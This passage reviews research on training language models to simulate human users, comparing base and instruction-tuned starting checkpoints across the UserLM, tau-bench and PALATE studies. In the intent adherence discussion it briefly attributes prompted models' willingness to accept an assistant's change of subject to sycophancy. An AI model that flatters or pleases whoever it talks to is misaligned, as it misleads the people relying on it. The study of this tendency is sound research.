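# Base or instruction-tuned starting checkpoints for training language models to simulate users

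## How a language model is trained to play the user, and where the training can start

A user simulator is a language model that writes the human side of a conversation with an AI assistant. A developer connects it to the assistant, gives it a goal such as getting a website converted into a PDF, and lets the two exchange messages until the simulated user ends the conversation. The developer can then grade the assistant on the transcript and may also use the grades to train it.

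Researchers simulate users because real people, though better test subjects, are expensive and change. Balog and Zhai (2024), in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, point out that nobody can rerun a user study exactly, because even the same person learns something in the first session and behaves differently in the next. A simulator costs little to run and makes the experiment repeatable. Volunteers could also hardly supply enough conversations to train an assistant. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, train assistants by reinforcement learning, in which the assistant tries out replies and gets a reward when a judge scores them well. One such run takes on the order of 100,000 simulated conversations.

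Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, note that if the simulator leaves out part of the task, the assistant looks as though it failed, and if the simulator behaves unlike real users, the results may not carry over to them. Most simulators today are assistant models prompted to act as users, and they tend to write like assistants, with cooperative, well-organized and complete messages. One possible remedy is to build the simulator from a model that has not yet been trained as an assistant.

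### Two stages of training, and the chat template

Developers make a chat assistant in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge text collection. A checkpoint is the model's weights saved at any point in training, and the checkpoint at the end of pretraining is a base model. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) describes base models as essentially text-completion models. Given a question, a base model may answer it or continue with more questions, since either could plausibly come next on a web page.

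The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with instruction tuning, which trains the model on prompts paired with good responses, and often continues with training on people's preferences between responses. The result is an instruction-tuned model.

Post-training also relies on a chat template, which uses role markers to show who is speaking in the single string of tokens that the model processes. In Meta's Llama 3 models, a short header naming the role (system, user or assistant) opens each turn and a special token closes it. Alibaba's Qwen models use different markers for the same purpose. The system turn holds standing instructions. To get a reply, the software adds an assistant header to the end of the string and lets the model continue. If it adds a user header instead, the model writes a user turn. Gul and colleagues changed their template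 in this way.

How good that user turn is depends on what the model has learned to predict, and here a convention of assistant training matters. The loss is the number that training pushes down: for each token, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. In pretraining every token counts. In instruction tuning, developers commonly set the loss to zero on everything except the response. With $\mathbf{P}_i$ for the $i$-th prompt and $r_i^{(j)}$ for the $j$-th token of its response $\mathbf{R}_i$, Chatterjee and colleagues write the conventional loss as

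$$\mathcal{L}_{IT} = -\,\frac{\sum_i \sum_j \log P\big(r_i^{(j)} \mid \mathbf{P}_i, r_i^{(1)}, \ldots, r_i^{(j-1)}\big)}{\sum_i |\mathbf{R}_i|}$$

The same masking applies to longer chats. In *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of instruction tuning on open data, the loss covers only the tokens after an assistant marker and before the next user marker. The usual reason, given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is that the model is supposed to learn to respond, and a loss on the prompt wastes training signal and can make the model memorize prompts.

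A typical instruction-tuned model has processed many user turns as context, but instruction tuning did not train it to predict what a user would write next. This may not be true of every assistant on the market, because some proposed training methods also count prompt tokens in the training loss. Chatterjee and colleagues cite two such proposals, one giving these tokens full weight and the other a small weight. In their own tests, some weight on the prompt gave the best result in 43 of 75 combinations of model, training data and benchmark.

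### Flipping the conversation: the UserLM recipe

In October 2025, a group at Microsoft Research published *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025), which describes a recipe for training a language model on the user's side of a conversation. The group used it to make two simulators, UserLM-1b and UserLM-8b, with roughly one and eight billion parameters. The machine-learning conference ICLR accepted the paper for 2026. Later work, including that of Suh and of Gul, largely follows the same recipe.

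The main method is to train the model on logs of real people talking to an assistant, with the person's turns as the targets. The assistant's replies, which are the targets in ordinary instruction tuning, become context.

A model trained only on this would produce user-like messages about anything, so it couldn't reliably test an assistant on a chosen topic such as algebra. Naous and colleagues therefore attach an intent to each conversation, a short description of the user's goal. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI assistant model, read each whole conversation and summarize the goal without its details, following three handwritten examples. They kept the intents vague because the simulator simply repeated the intent when it contained everything the user would say. They also trained simulators without intents. These still predicted user turns better when given an intent at test time, but the simulators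 trained with intents gained the most.

People rarely say when they are finished with a conversation, so the recipe adds a token to the vocabulary to mark the end. The model has to produce this token after the assistant's last reply. A conversation with $K$ user turns therefore yields $K+1$ training samples, one for each turn and one for the ending.

Naous and colleagues state the objective in words, as modeling the distribution of user utterances given the intent and the conversation so far. In symbols, take an intent $c$, user turns $u_1, \ldots, u_K$ and assistant replies $a_1, \ldots, a_K$, and let $u_{K+1}$ be the end token. The loss for one conversation is then

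$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{K+1} \log P_\theta\big(u_t \mid c, u_1, a_1, \ldots, u_{t-1}, a_{t-1}\big)$$

where the log-probability of a turn is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

One of the three example conversations in the GPT-4o prompt shows how this works. A user asks about a drug called allertine, then about antihistamines in general, then about giving up sugar. The intent says that the user wants information on weight-loss strategies and on whether certain medications cause weight gain. Three user turns give four samples:

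| Sample | What the model receives | What it has to predict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The intent | "does allertine cause weight gain" |
| 2 | The intent, the first question and its answer | "do antihistamines cause weight gain" |
| 3 | The intent, both questions and both answers | "how much weight can i lose by cutting sugar for 40 days" |
| 4 | The intent and the whole conversation | The end-of-conversation token |

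The user writes without capitals or question marks, jumps from antihistamines to sugar without a transition, and doesn't say thanks at the end. The simulator has to learn to write this way. The intent mentions weight-loss strategies from sample 1 onward, although the user doesn't ask about them until the third question. That is reasonable, since real users also know more about what they want than their first message shows.

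Suh and colleagues get the same effect with less repetition by feeding in each conversation once, as a single sequence, and computing the loss on all of its user turns together. They include the token that closes each turn, so the model also learns when to end a turn.

The conversations come from WildChat, a public collection of chats between ChatGPT and people in 192 countries. It held 478,498 conversations in English, but many were near-copies, including 81,196 from one prompt template. Removing the near-copies left 384,336. Naous and colleagues split these by user, so that nobody's conversations appear in both training and testing. That gave 343,951 for training, 22,442 for validation and 17,943 for testing.

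The training conversations yielded 1,047,930 samples, about three each, so they average only about two user turns. The test set has more than seven samples per conversation, so test scores are weighted toward longer conversations than most of those in the training set.

The training settings are ordinary, with a learning rate of 2e-5, batches of 1,024 samples and a maximum length of 2,048 tokens. Training the larger model took 227 hours on four A6000 graphics cards. The maximum length is tight, given how long assistant replies are. Suh and colleagues allowed 16,384 tokens and still had to drop some conversations, though fewer than 1 percent.

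The sources are inconsistent about which model UserLM-8b started from. Naous and colleagues name Llama3-8b-Base, as does the text of Microsoft's *UserLM-8b model card*, but the card's metadata lists Llama-3.1-8B. Both are base models, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the question of base against instruction-tuned, but it matters to anyone trying to reproduce the result.

Naous and colleagues used full fine-tuning, which updates every weight in the model. The common alternative, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), uses less memory. It freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and learns two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the layer uses $W + BA$. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries, while $B$ and $A$ at rank 16 have about 131,000 together. For a simulator, the choice could matter for more than memory use, because LoRA on an instruction-tuned model keeps the assistant's weights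 and adds a small correction, while full fine-tuning can overwrite them. Suh and colleagues also used full fine-tuning, so neither recipe shows what LoRA would do.

### Measuring the fit: perplexity

The quickest check on a trained simulator is whether it predicts what real users wrote. The standard measure is perplexity. For $N$ tokens of test text,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = e^{H}, \qquad H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} -\log P(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})$$

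where $w_t$ is the $t$-th token and $H$ is the average negative log-probability per token. Suppose a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Then $H$ is $\log 4$ and the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had been choosing evenly among four options each time. Lower is better.

A user simulator's perplexity is measured on the tokens in the user's turns. Giving UserLM-8b the user's intent lowers its perplexity from 5.60 to 4.33 on the WildChat test set, and from 14.92 to 7.42 on PRISM, a separate collection of 8,011 conversations not used in training. Suh and colleagues put typical perplexity on human utterances at 20 or more, and attribute the much lower values in this work to the intent.

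Perplexity is a limited guide to simulator quality. Scores are not directly comparable between models that tokenize text differently, so comparing a Llama simulator with a Qwen one is risky. The test also bases every prediction on a real conversation up to that point. In use, the simulator has to continue from its own earlier messages and from the replies of an assistant that may be nothing like the ChatGPT in the logs. Suh and colleagues warn that a simulator can become unrealistic under these conditions, and a good perplexity score would not reveal it.

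### Four ways to build a simulator

There are two possible starting checkpoints, and a developer can either prompt the model or fine-tune it on real users' turns. That makes four set-ups:

| Starting checkpoint | Prompt only | Fine-tuned on real user turns |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Prompted base model | Base-start simulator |
| Instruction-tuned model | Prompted simulator | Instruct-start simulator |

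The prompted simulator is by far the most common, because it needs no data and no training. The prompts can be elaborate. One that Suh and colleagues borrowed from earlier work tells the model that it is not an AI and that it should put in minimal effort and sometimes misspell words. The chat template can also make it harder for a model to stay in the user role. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), most of the prompted models kept to that role better when the researchers swapped the labels in the chat history, so that the simulator's own messages appeared under the assistant marker. That fits with their training, in which they learned to write the assistant's messages. Google's Gemma 3 did well without the swap.

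Researchers rarely use prompted base models as working user simulators. Naous and colleagues measured the perplexity of two such models but did not include them in tests of conversational behavior.

Fine-tuned user simulators are currently trained from both base and instruction-tuned checkpoints. UserLM-1b and UserLM-8b, the best-known simulators trained from base models, are examples of the first kind. Suh and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Gul and colleagues built a successor to UserLM by repeating its training on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and then adding reinforcement learning. Two of the four people on that paper, Laban and Neville, had also worked on UserLM.

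Instruction tuning, the second stage of training, could help or hinder a model that has to learn the user's role. There is a decent case that it helps, since an instruction-tuned model already handles the chat template and can stay coherent over several turns. It has also had long practice in following system messages, which is how the simulated user's intent is given to it. But the same training pushed the model's writing toward complete, tidy, obliging text, and training on a million samples of people typing carelessly may not fully undo that. Naous and colleagues found that starting from a base model gave better results on most of their measures, though they also had to filter UserLM-8b's output before using it in simulations.

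Much of the evidence that seems relevant to choosing between base and instruction-tuned checkpoints does not isolate the effect of the checkpoint. If a simulator fine-tuned from a base checkpoint on real users' conversations beats an instruction-tuned model that was only prompted to act as a user, the fine-tuning could account for the whole gap. A fair test has to fine-tune both checkpoints of the same model on the same conversations with the same settings.

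## Tests of prompted models: the assistant habits present before any user training

The easiest way to see which assistant habits fine-tuning has to remove is to prompt an instruction-tuned model to act as a user and compare its behavior with that of real users.

*In-Context Learning User Simulators for Task-Oriented Dialog Systems* (Terragni, Filipavicius and colleagues, 2023) is an early report of some simulated users starting to act as the assistant. The team had three models play customers who wanted restaurants, hotels and trains, with a goal and two example conversations in the prompt. One customer asked what a restaurant cost, got a goodbye instead of an answer, and then answered its own question with "It is 57 pounds per person". Another was supposed to be seeking help after a robbery, but said "Thanks for contacting us" and gave out the police's phone number.

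Terragni and colleagues suspected that the cause was the training data, which mostly teaches models to imitate assistants. The robbery example is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the phone number came from an assistant's line in an example conversation and the model may have copied it from the prompt. That model was FLAN-T5, which is instruction-tuned but not a chat assistant.

One of the three models, the original LLaMA with 7 billion parameters, was a base model. Its messages averaged about 11 tokens, compared with 12.6 for people and 16 to 17 for GPT-3.5. But it kept asking "Can you tell me about the restaurant?", and at most 7 percent of its conversations succeeded, compared with about 30 percent for GPT-3.5. The two models differ in far more than assistant training, so this is only a hint that a base model might be less wordy but also less coherent.

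### Simulated customers against real ones

Two studies gave people and simulators the same tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which a customer-service agent handles orders or flights for a user with written instructions. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 simulators worked through the benchmark's 165 tasks with the same agent. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 of the retail tasks, with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria.

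The clearest difference is politeness. Zhou and colleagues classed 49.0 percent of GPT-4o's turns as polite, against 15.3 percent of people's. Seshadri and colleagues found markers such as "please" and "thank you" in 39.2 percent of simulated turns and 19.9 percent of human ones. GPT-4o also hedged in 14.6 percent of turns, against 7.3 percent for people, with lines like "I think I might want to return this item, if that's okay..."

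The evidence on length is mixed. In Zhou's study, only 1.0 percent of GPT-4o's turns were short, compared with 29.0 percent of people's, yet Seshadri and colleagues found similar numbers of words per turn for simulated and human users. These findings are compatible because a simulator that writes fifteen words every time can have the same average as a person who writes three words and then twenty-seven. Simulators may match people's average length but write too few very short messages. Long messages also aren't unique to assistant models. A rule-based simulator that Terragni and colleagues used as a baseline averaged 17.4 tokens, more than GPT-3.5.

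Prompted simulators also tend to state the whole request at once. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated customer who opens with a full name, email address, order number and order date, where a real one would say "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah". *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites MirrorBench, SimulatorArena and other work for the complaint that simulated messages are too long, too formal and too full of explanation. Jeong, Lee and colleagues also asked Qwen 3.5 9B to write a request for help with flat-pack furniture, without telling it to write as a user. The model wrote a message asking the assistant to help by "reviewing the instruction manual, organizing all the parts and tools", and more, so this is its default style of making a request.

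Over-complete requests may be a smaller problem than tone. Zhou and colleagues score how closely each simulator resembles people, from 0 to 100. The twelve prompted models in their main results score 56 to 89 on how they release information but 22 to 61 on communication style. Over-complete requests may also not be purely an assistant habit, since UserLM-8b, which started from a base model, put nearly twice as many names, numbers and other identifiers into each turn as people did.

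Simulators are also more cooperative than people. When the agent is unhelpful, a real customer might write "This is ridiculous... why can't you just waive the fees", while a simulator politely tries something else. GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1 percent of turns, compared with 8.4 percent for people, but these figures come from word matching across all turns, not just those after a mistake. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators. They blamed the user alone for 62.2 percent of the failures with people and 40.0 percent of those with simulators.

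A model prompted to play a struggling user doesn't behave much like a struggling person. Jeong and colleagues had Qwen 3.5 9B play a confused student in SimulatorArena's math-tutoring task. It asked questions in 75.1 percent of its messages, compared with 37.1 percent for real students, and showed a misunderstanding in 3.6 percent, compared with 21.5 percent for real students. Simulated users like this make an assistant's job easier. In Zhou's study, the agent succeeded on 63.6 percent of tasks with people and on as many as 77.8 percent with simulators.

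### The six UserLM tests

The τ-bench studies describe customers in a service chat. Naous and colleagues designed six tests that are more general alongside UserLM, and applied them to four prompted models and to trained simulators. They told the prompted models that users make typos, are lazy about typing and spread information over several turns, and warned them not to overdo these habits.

First-turn diversity asks whether a simulator's opening messages use different words from one another. Naous and colleagues sampled 2,000 openings and compared them in pairs using the Jaccard index, the number of words two messages share divided by the number of distinct words in both. They treat a higher score as more diverse, so the reported figure must be the complement. For messages with word sets $A$ and $B$,

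$$D(A,B) = 100\left(1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}\right)$$

averaged over the pairs.

Intent overlap measures how much the simulator's wording overlaps with the intent, excluding common words such as "the". Naous and colleagues take low overlap as a sign that the simulator reveals its goal gradually and in its own words. A simulator that wandered off the subject would also have low overlap, so the score needs to be read alongside the others.

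The ending test uses real conversations from PRISM and checks whether the simulator ends them where the person did. Precision $P$ is the share of the simulator's endings that were real endings, and recall $R$ is the share of real endings at which the simulator also ended the conversation. The score is $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, multiplied by 100.

Pangram, a detector of AI-written text, estimates the probability that a person wrote each of 2,000 opening messages. The naturalness score is the average of these estimates. All the messages are between 50 and 200 tokens long because the detector needs enough text. This range excludes the very short messages that people write much more often than GPT-4o does.

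Role adherence measures whether the simulator answers its own question when the assistant asks it to. The user's first turn is one of 2,000 multiple-choice questions from the CommonsenseQA dataset, such as one about the nickname of the monster that the beauty loved. GPT-4o, playing the assistant, says that it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. The simulator fails if its next turn contains one or two of the choices. Naous and colleagues ignore turns that list every choice, since these repeat the question.

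The test of intent adherence is similar and uses 2,000 open questions from the NaturalQuestions dataset. In one example, a user asks who sang "I'm a Nut", and the assistant says it doesn't know and suggests exploring unusual instruments instead. GPT-4o then judges whether the simulator's reply returns to the original question or accepts the new topic.

| Test | Llama3.2-1b-Instruct | Llama3-8b-Instruct | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | People |
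|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-turn diversity (higher is better) | 81.36 | 81.31 | 66.10 | 74.42 | 94.01 |
| Intent overlap (lower is better) | 15.72 | 23.95 | 9.66 | 7.68 | 1.68 |
| Ending, F1 (higher is better) | 3.47 | 3.51 | 15.31 | 1.38 | not measured |
| Naturalness (higher is better) | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 3.31 | 90.15 |
| Role adherence, % (higher is better) | 77.55 | 63.25 | 80.20 | 38.85 | not measured |
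| Intent adherence, % (higher is better) | 54.95 | 78.05 | 88.70 | 70.95 | not measured |

The naturalness gap is very large, and asking the models for typos and laziness barely narrowed it. Naous and colleagues point out that such detectors mostly pick up assistant-style text. A score near zero therefore means that the simulated user still writes like an assistant, but a high score wouldn't prove that it writes like a user.

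GPT-4o almost never ends a conversation. Its F1 score for endings is 1.38 out of 100, which would mean it caught about 7 in 1,000 of the real ones if all its endings were correct. The instructions may be partly responsible, because they told prompted models to stop once the goal was fulfilled, and people also stop when they are bored or fed up.

Prompted models are bad at judging when a user would leave, and in some set-ups they end the conversation too early rather than too late. Terragni and colleagues saw simulators quit before reaching their goal because the booking system had said something like "Have a good day". Jeong and colleagues showed models 735 real conversations, each eight turns long, and asked after every turn whether the user would leave. GPT 5.4 predicted an early exit in 26.0 percent of them and Gemini 3 Flash in 59.4 percent, and neither identified the right turn more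 than 10.7 percent of the time.

GPT-4o gave an answer in 61 percent of the role adherence conversations, although it was supposed to be asking the question. This is the best measurement of role reversion in prompted models, but the result also depends on obedience, because the assistant explicitly asks for the answer, and on knowledge, because a stronger model is more likely to know it. Naous and colleagues also didn't test real people. Someone who asks a quiz question and hears "could you just tell me?" might well guess, and the guess would count as a failure.

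The intent adherence test also has no human score. Prompted models accepted the assistant's change of subject in 11 to 45 percent of cases, which seems high for a user with a specific question, such as who sang a particular song. Naous and colleagues suspect the cause is sycophancy, the tendency of assistant models to please whoever they are talking to.

None of these studies counts offers of help separately. They include only occasional examples, such as Terragni's robbery victim, so there is much less evidence for this habit than for politeness or unnatural style.

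### Do better assistants make worse simulators?

Naous and colleagues call it a surprising finding that "better assistants yield worse simulators". In their table, the larger model wins three of the six tests in both the Llama and GPT-4o pairs, but their text says that the larger Llama model wins only one and GPT-4o beats GPT-4o-mini on two.

The 8b Llama model is clearly worse than the smaller one on intent overlap and role adherence, and clearly better on intent adherence. The differences in ending conversations (better by 0.04), naturalness (better by 0.06) and diversity (worse by 0.05) are tiny. GPT-4o has more varied openings than GPT-4o-mini, copies less from the intent and is slightly more natural, but it is much worse at ending conversations and adhering to its role and intent. Only role adherence is clearly worse for the larger model in both pairs.

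Naous and colleagues also rely on perplexity. Given the intent, the 8b Llama assistant predicts real users' turns in WildChat worse than the 1b assistant does, with a perplexity of 21.40 against 16.08. But the 8b base model is also worse than the 1b base model, at 48.13 against 29.09, and neither has had assistant training. Some other difference between the 8b and 1b models, which come from different Llama releases, must explain at least part of the gap.

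Zhou and colleagues tested a broader sample of 31 simulators. They combined their measures of behavior, agent success and user ratings into one index from 0 to 100, on which people score 92.7. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o were nearly equal, at 72.1 and 71.2. Zhou and colleagues also compared the index with the models' ratings as assistants on Chatbot Arena. Stronger models in OpenAI's GPT series tended to be better simulators, but the other families showed no reliable relationship. So a better assistant isn't dependably a better simulator, as Naous and colleagues also say in their discussion. The results don't support the stronger claim that improving the assistant makes the simulator worse.

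### How far prompting can remove the habits

These studies may just have used bad prompts. Seshadri and colleagues told simulated users to be less polite, and this narrowed the gap in agent success for some of the groups of people that the simulator had matched worst. Jeong and colleagues got a larger effect with GPT 5.4 in the tutoring task. Its similarity to real students rose from 2.75 to 3.59 on a five-point scale when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and included the particular student's profile and message length. A developer simulating users who haven't written anything yet won't have that information.

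Zhou and colleagues tried to fix this with a prompt based on their findings about real customers. On 50 tasks with GPT-5-mini, some traits moved closer to people's, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real users grew from 0.18 to 0.29. The trial was small and tested only one prompt, so a better one may exist, but it shows that correcting one habit can disturb others.

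Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of how people type could remove a habit that survives any amount of prompting. We therefore can't infer from GPT-4o's naturalness score of 3.31 what a simulator trained from an instruct checkpoint would score. Some habits may also be easier to train away than others. Learning to end a conversation could be fairly easy, since the UserLM recipe includes an explicit ending in every training conversation, but unnatural style may be harder to remove because it affects every word choice.

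## Controlled comparisons of the two starting points

Very few researchers have compared a base model with its instruction-tuned version after fine-tuning both on the same users' turns. Naous and colleagues did this in an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a method and keeps the rest the same. Their results are the best evidence available on which checkpoint to start from, and they mostly favor the base model. A much smaller ablation, from a benchmark for role-playing chatbots, leans toward the instruction-tuned model at one model size, but it tested too few messages to be conclusive.

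### The UserLM ablation: perplexity

Naous and colleagues trained four simulators on the same WildChat conversations, starting from the base and instruct versions of Llama3.2-1b and Llama3-8b. The two that started from base checkpoints are UserLM-1b and UserLM-8b. The paper describes a single training set-up and mentions no separate tuning for the instruct checkpoints.

This table gives perplexity on real users' turns in PRISM, which none of the simulators were trained on. It includes the original models' scores before any training on user turns.

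| Size | Base model, untrained | Base-start simulator | Instruct model, prompted | Instruct-start simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1b | 53.54 | 10.33 | 20.80 | 18.45 |
| 8b | 40.86 | 7.42 | 36.29 | 27.25 |

At 8b, the base-start simulator assigns, by geometric mean, about 3.7 times as much probability to each token a real user wrote as the instruct-start simulator. Over a ten-token message, this compounds to a factor of more than 400,000. At 1b, the factor is about 1.8 per token, or roughly 330 over ten tokens. The two simulators' perplexities are directly comparable because the base and instruct versions of a Llama model split text into tokens in the same way.

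All of these scores are probably for models that received the user's intent. Naous and colleagues mention the two instruct-start values in their discussion without specifying this, but they report that the base start is ahead at both sizes. That would not be true at 1b if the instruct-start score of 18.45 were for a model without the intent, because UserLM-1b scores 18.58 without it.

The instruct-start scores are strange, so the gap may be less decisive than it looks. Training on a million samples lowered perplexity from 40.86 to 7.42 for the 8b base model, but only from 36.29 to 27.25 for the 8b instruct model. The loss fell by 1.71 for the base model and 0.29 for the instruct model. At 1b, it fell by 1.65 and 0.12. Judging by perplexity alone, the instruct models learned almost nothing from the users' turns, but the six tests below show that their behavior changed greatly.

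A few very bad predictions could produce this pattern, since perplexity rises sharply when a model gives the actual next token a very low probability. If the instruct-start simulator matched the base-start one on nine tokens out of ten but gave the tenth a probability 440,000 times lower, that alone would account for the whole gap at 8b. The bad predictions might come from a real assistant habit, such as near-certainty that a message will continue in a tidy way, or from a formatting problem that has little to do with how the simulator writes. The learning rate may also have happened to suit the base models better. Naous and colleagues don't break the scores down by type of token, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

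The 8b instruct-start simulator also has a worse (higher) perplexity than the 1b one, although it does better or about equally well on most of the behavioral tests. For these reasons, the behavioral results deserve more weight than the perplexities.

### The UserLM ablation: behavior

Naous and colleagues also ran all four simulators through the six tests that they had used on prompted models. The results, with people's scores where they exist, were:

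| Test | 1b, instruct start | 1b, base start | 8b, instruct start | 8b, base start | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-turn diversity (higher is better) | 89.02 | 90.90 | 89.04 | 94.55 | 94.01 |
| Intent overlap (lower is better) | 8.40 | 3.07 | 8.88 | 2.69 | 1.68 |
| Ending, F1 (higher is better) | 45.21 | 56.83 | 56.96 | 63.54 | not measured |
| Naturalness (higher is better) | 53.79 | 78.96 | 56.54 | 80.21 | 90.15 |
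| Role adherence, % (higher is better) | 91.13 | 91.30 | 95.45 | 93.95 | not measured |
| Intent adherence, % (higher is better) | 98.00 | 93.55 | 97.75 | 94.65 | not measured |

An arrow in the original table marks higher intent overlap as better. This is a misprint, because the paper's definition of the test and its main results table both treat lower overlap as better.

Three of the tests have a human score, so we can calculate how much of the distance between a prompted assistant and real people each simulator covers. If $p$ is the score of the prompted instruct model of the same size, $h$ the score of people and $s$ the score of the simulator, the share of the gap that the simulator closes is

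$$g = \frac{s - p}{h - p}$$

For naturalness at 8b, the prompted model scores 0.20 and people score 90.15. The instruct start closes $(56.54 - 0.20)/(90.15 - 0.20)$, or 63 percent of the gap, and the base start closes 89 percent. The same calculation for the other scores gives:

| Share of the gap closed | 1b, instruct start | 1b, base start | 8b, instruct start | 8b, base start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
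| Naturalness | 60% | 88% | 63% | 89% |
| Intent overlap | 52% | 90% | 68% | 95% |
| First-turn diversity | 61% | 75% | 61% | 104% |

Fine-tuning accounts for most of the improvement from either start, but models that start from an instruct checkpoint keep much of the assistant's style. Pangram, the detector behind the naturalness score, estimates the average probability that an AI wrote the message at 43 percent for the 8b instruct start, 20 percent for the base start and 10 percent for real users. Going from 1b to 8b adds less than 3 points of naturalness from either start, so a bigger model of the same kind would probably not remove the remaining assistant style.

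Copying from the intent also persists after fine-tuning. At 8b, the instruct-start simulator's overlap with its intent is more than five times as high as people's. It is even higher than that of GPT-4o, which was only prompted to act as a user (8.88 against 7.68). A developer who fine-tunes an instruct model and then gives it a detailed intent can expect it to repeat a fair amount of that intent in the conversation.

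Both style tests, naturalness and diversity, cover only opening messages. UserLM's perplexity advantage over prompted models is also greatest in the opening message, according to a turn-by-turn breakdown by Naous and colleagues. In later messages, a model can imitate the user's earlier turns, so the difference between the two starting points could well be smaller there.

Fine-tuning matters more than the starting checkpoint for learning when to end a conversation. The 8b instruct model's F1 score rose from 3.51 when prompted to 56.96 when fine-tuned, and starting from the base model added only another 6.58 points. At 1b, the base model's advantage was larger, at 11.62 points. Prompted GPT-4o-mini often missed endings, but when it did end a conversation, the real user usually had too. F1 combines both kinds of error, so it doesn't distinguish whether the simulators trained from instruct checkpoints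 still miss endings or now end conversations at the wrong times.

Fine-tuning nearly eliminates role reversion from both starts. In the role adherence test, the prompted 8b instruct model answered its own quiz question in 735 of 2,000 conversations. After fine-tuning, the instruct-start simulator did so in 91 and the base-start simulator in 121. At 1b, the two starts perform equally well. This is encouraging for anyone who has to use an instruct checkpoint, but the test covers only one kind of slip at one point in a scripted exchange. A simulator could pass it and still start giving advice ten turns into a real conversation.

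The instruct-start simulator sticks to its intent better. When the assistant proposed a different topic, the 8b instruct-start simulator failed to return to its original question in 45 of 2,000 conversations, against 107 for the base start. At 1b the counts were 40 and 129. The base start therefore fails two to three times as often, which matters to someone who runs thousands of simulated conversations and has to deal with the failures. Naous and colleagues describe the two starts as similar on this test, which is fair judging by success rates.

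This advantage and the copying may both come from the same trait. A simulator that stays close to its initial wording will naturally return to its question when the assistant goes off topic. USP-8b, a third simulator in the same study, fits this explanation. Another group trained it from the same Llama3-8b base model on 94,874 conversations from a different collection. Its intent adherence is 97.55 percent, as high as that of the instruct starts, and its intent overlap is 6.33, more than twice UserLM-8b's. A base start can therefore produce strong intent adherence, though perhaps with more copying.

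USP-8b scores 77.73 for naturalness, close to UserLM-8b's 80.21 and far above the 56.54 of the simulator that was trained on UserLM-8b's data but didn't start from a base checkpoint. USP-8b and UserLM-8b differ in both training method and data, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but their similar scores suggest that UserLM-8b's naturalness doesn't depend on the details of its training method and data.

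### How far to trust it

The starting checkpoint matters more than model size for some of these traits. UserLM-1b has about an eighth of the parameters of the 8b instruct-start simulator, but beats it on diversity, intent overlap and naturalness, and almost equals it on ending conversations. It loses only on role and intent adherence. On this evidence, a small base model would be a better starting point than a larger instruct model for a developer who mainly wants realistic wording.

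The naturalness gap is too large to be explained by chance in which test messages were chosen. With 2,000 messages per simulator, the standard error of the difference between two scores is at most 1.6 points, and the gaps are 25.2 points at 1b and 23.7 at 8b. The differences in intent adherence are about seven standard errors at 1b and five at 8b. The difference in role adherence is only about two standard errors at 8b and changes sign at 1b, so it's safest to treat the two starting points as equal on role adherence.

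Chance in the training itself is harder to rule out, because Naous and colleagues report only one run for each simulator. Two runs from the same checkpoint can behave somewhat differently because of the order in which the model sees the data. Repeating the long 8b run would have been expensive, but the 1b model took only 62 hours to train, and a few repeats at that size would have been useful. The two sizes do serve as a rough replication of each other. At both sizes, the base start does better on naturalness, intent overlap, diversity and ending, and the instruct start does better on intent adherence.

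A more serious worry is that the same hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that the developer chooses before training, may not suit both starts. An instruct model might need a higher learning rate or more passes through the data to overcome its earlier tuning, and the odd perplexities are a reason to suspect that its training could have gone better. The ablation shows that an instruct start is worse under this recipe, but another recipe might bring it level.

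The tests also don't count polite phrases or offers of help, or compare message lengths, although these habits are among the most obvious in prompted simulators. Politeness presumably lowers the naturalness score, since Pangram tests for assistant-style text, but many different combinations of traits could produce a score of 56.54. The PALATE ablation below doesn't count these habits either.

The comparison of starting points also leaves out coherence. Naous and colleagues later had UserLM-8b hold whole conversations about programming and math problems, but they compared it with prompted GPT models, not with the instruct-start simulator. The study therefore doesn't show whether the instruct-start simulator would have needed the same output filters as UserLM-8b, which someone choosing a checkpoint would want to know.

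### The PALATE ablation: one simulator per person

Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, trained simulators for PALATE, their benchmark for role-playing agents, which are chatbots that play a fictional character for entertainment or company. Because people want different things from such a chatbot, the team built a separate simulator for each of five volunteers, who had each written about 1,000 messages to characters played by DeepSeek V4 Flash. They followed the UserLM approach, with the character in the assistant's place and a quit signal at the end of sessions that finished naturally.

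To choose a model, Zhu and colleagues compared several set-ups on two of the volunteers, for whom they had 732 and 858 training samples. They used Qwen3.5 in two sizes, 4B and 35B-A3B. The larger one has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them per token.

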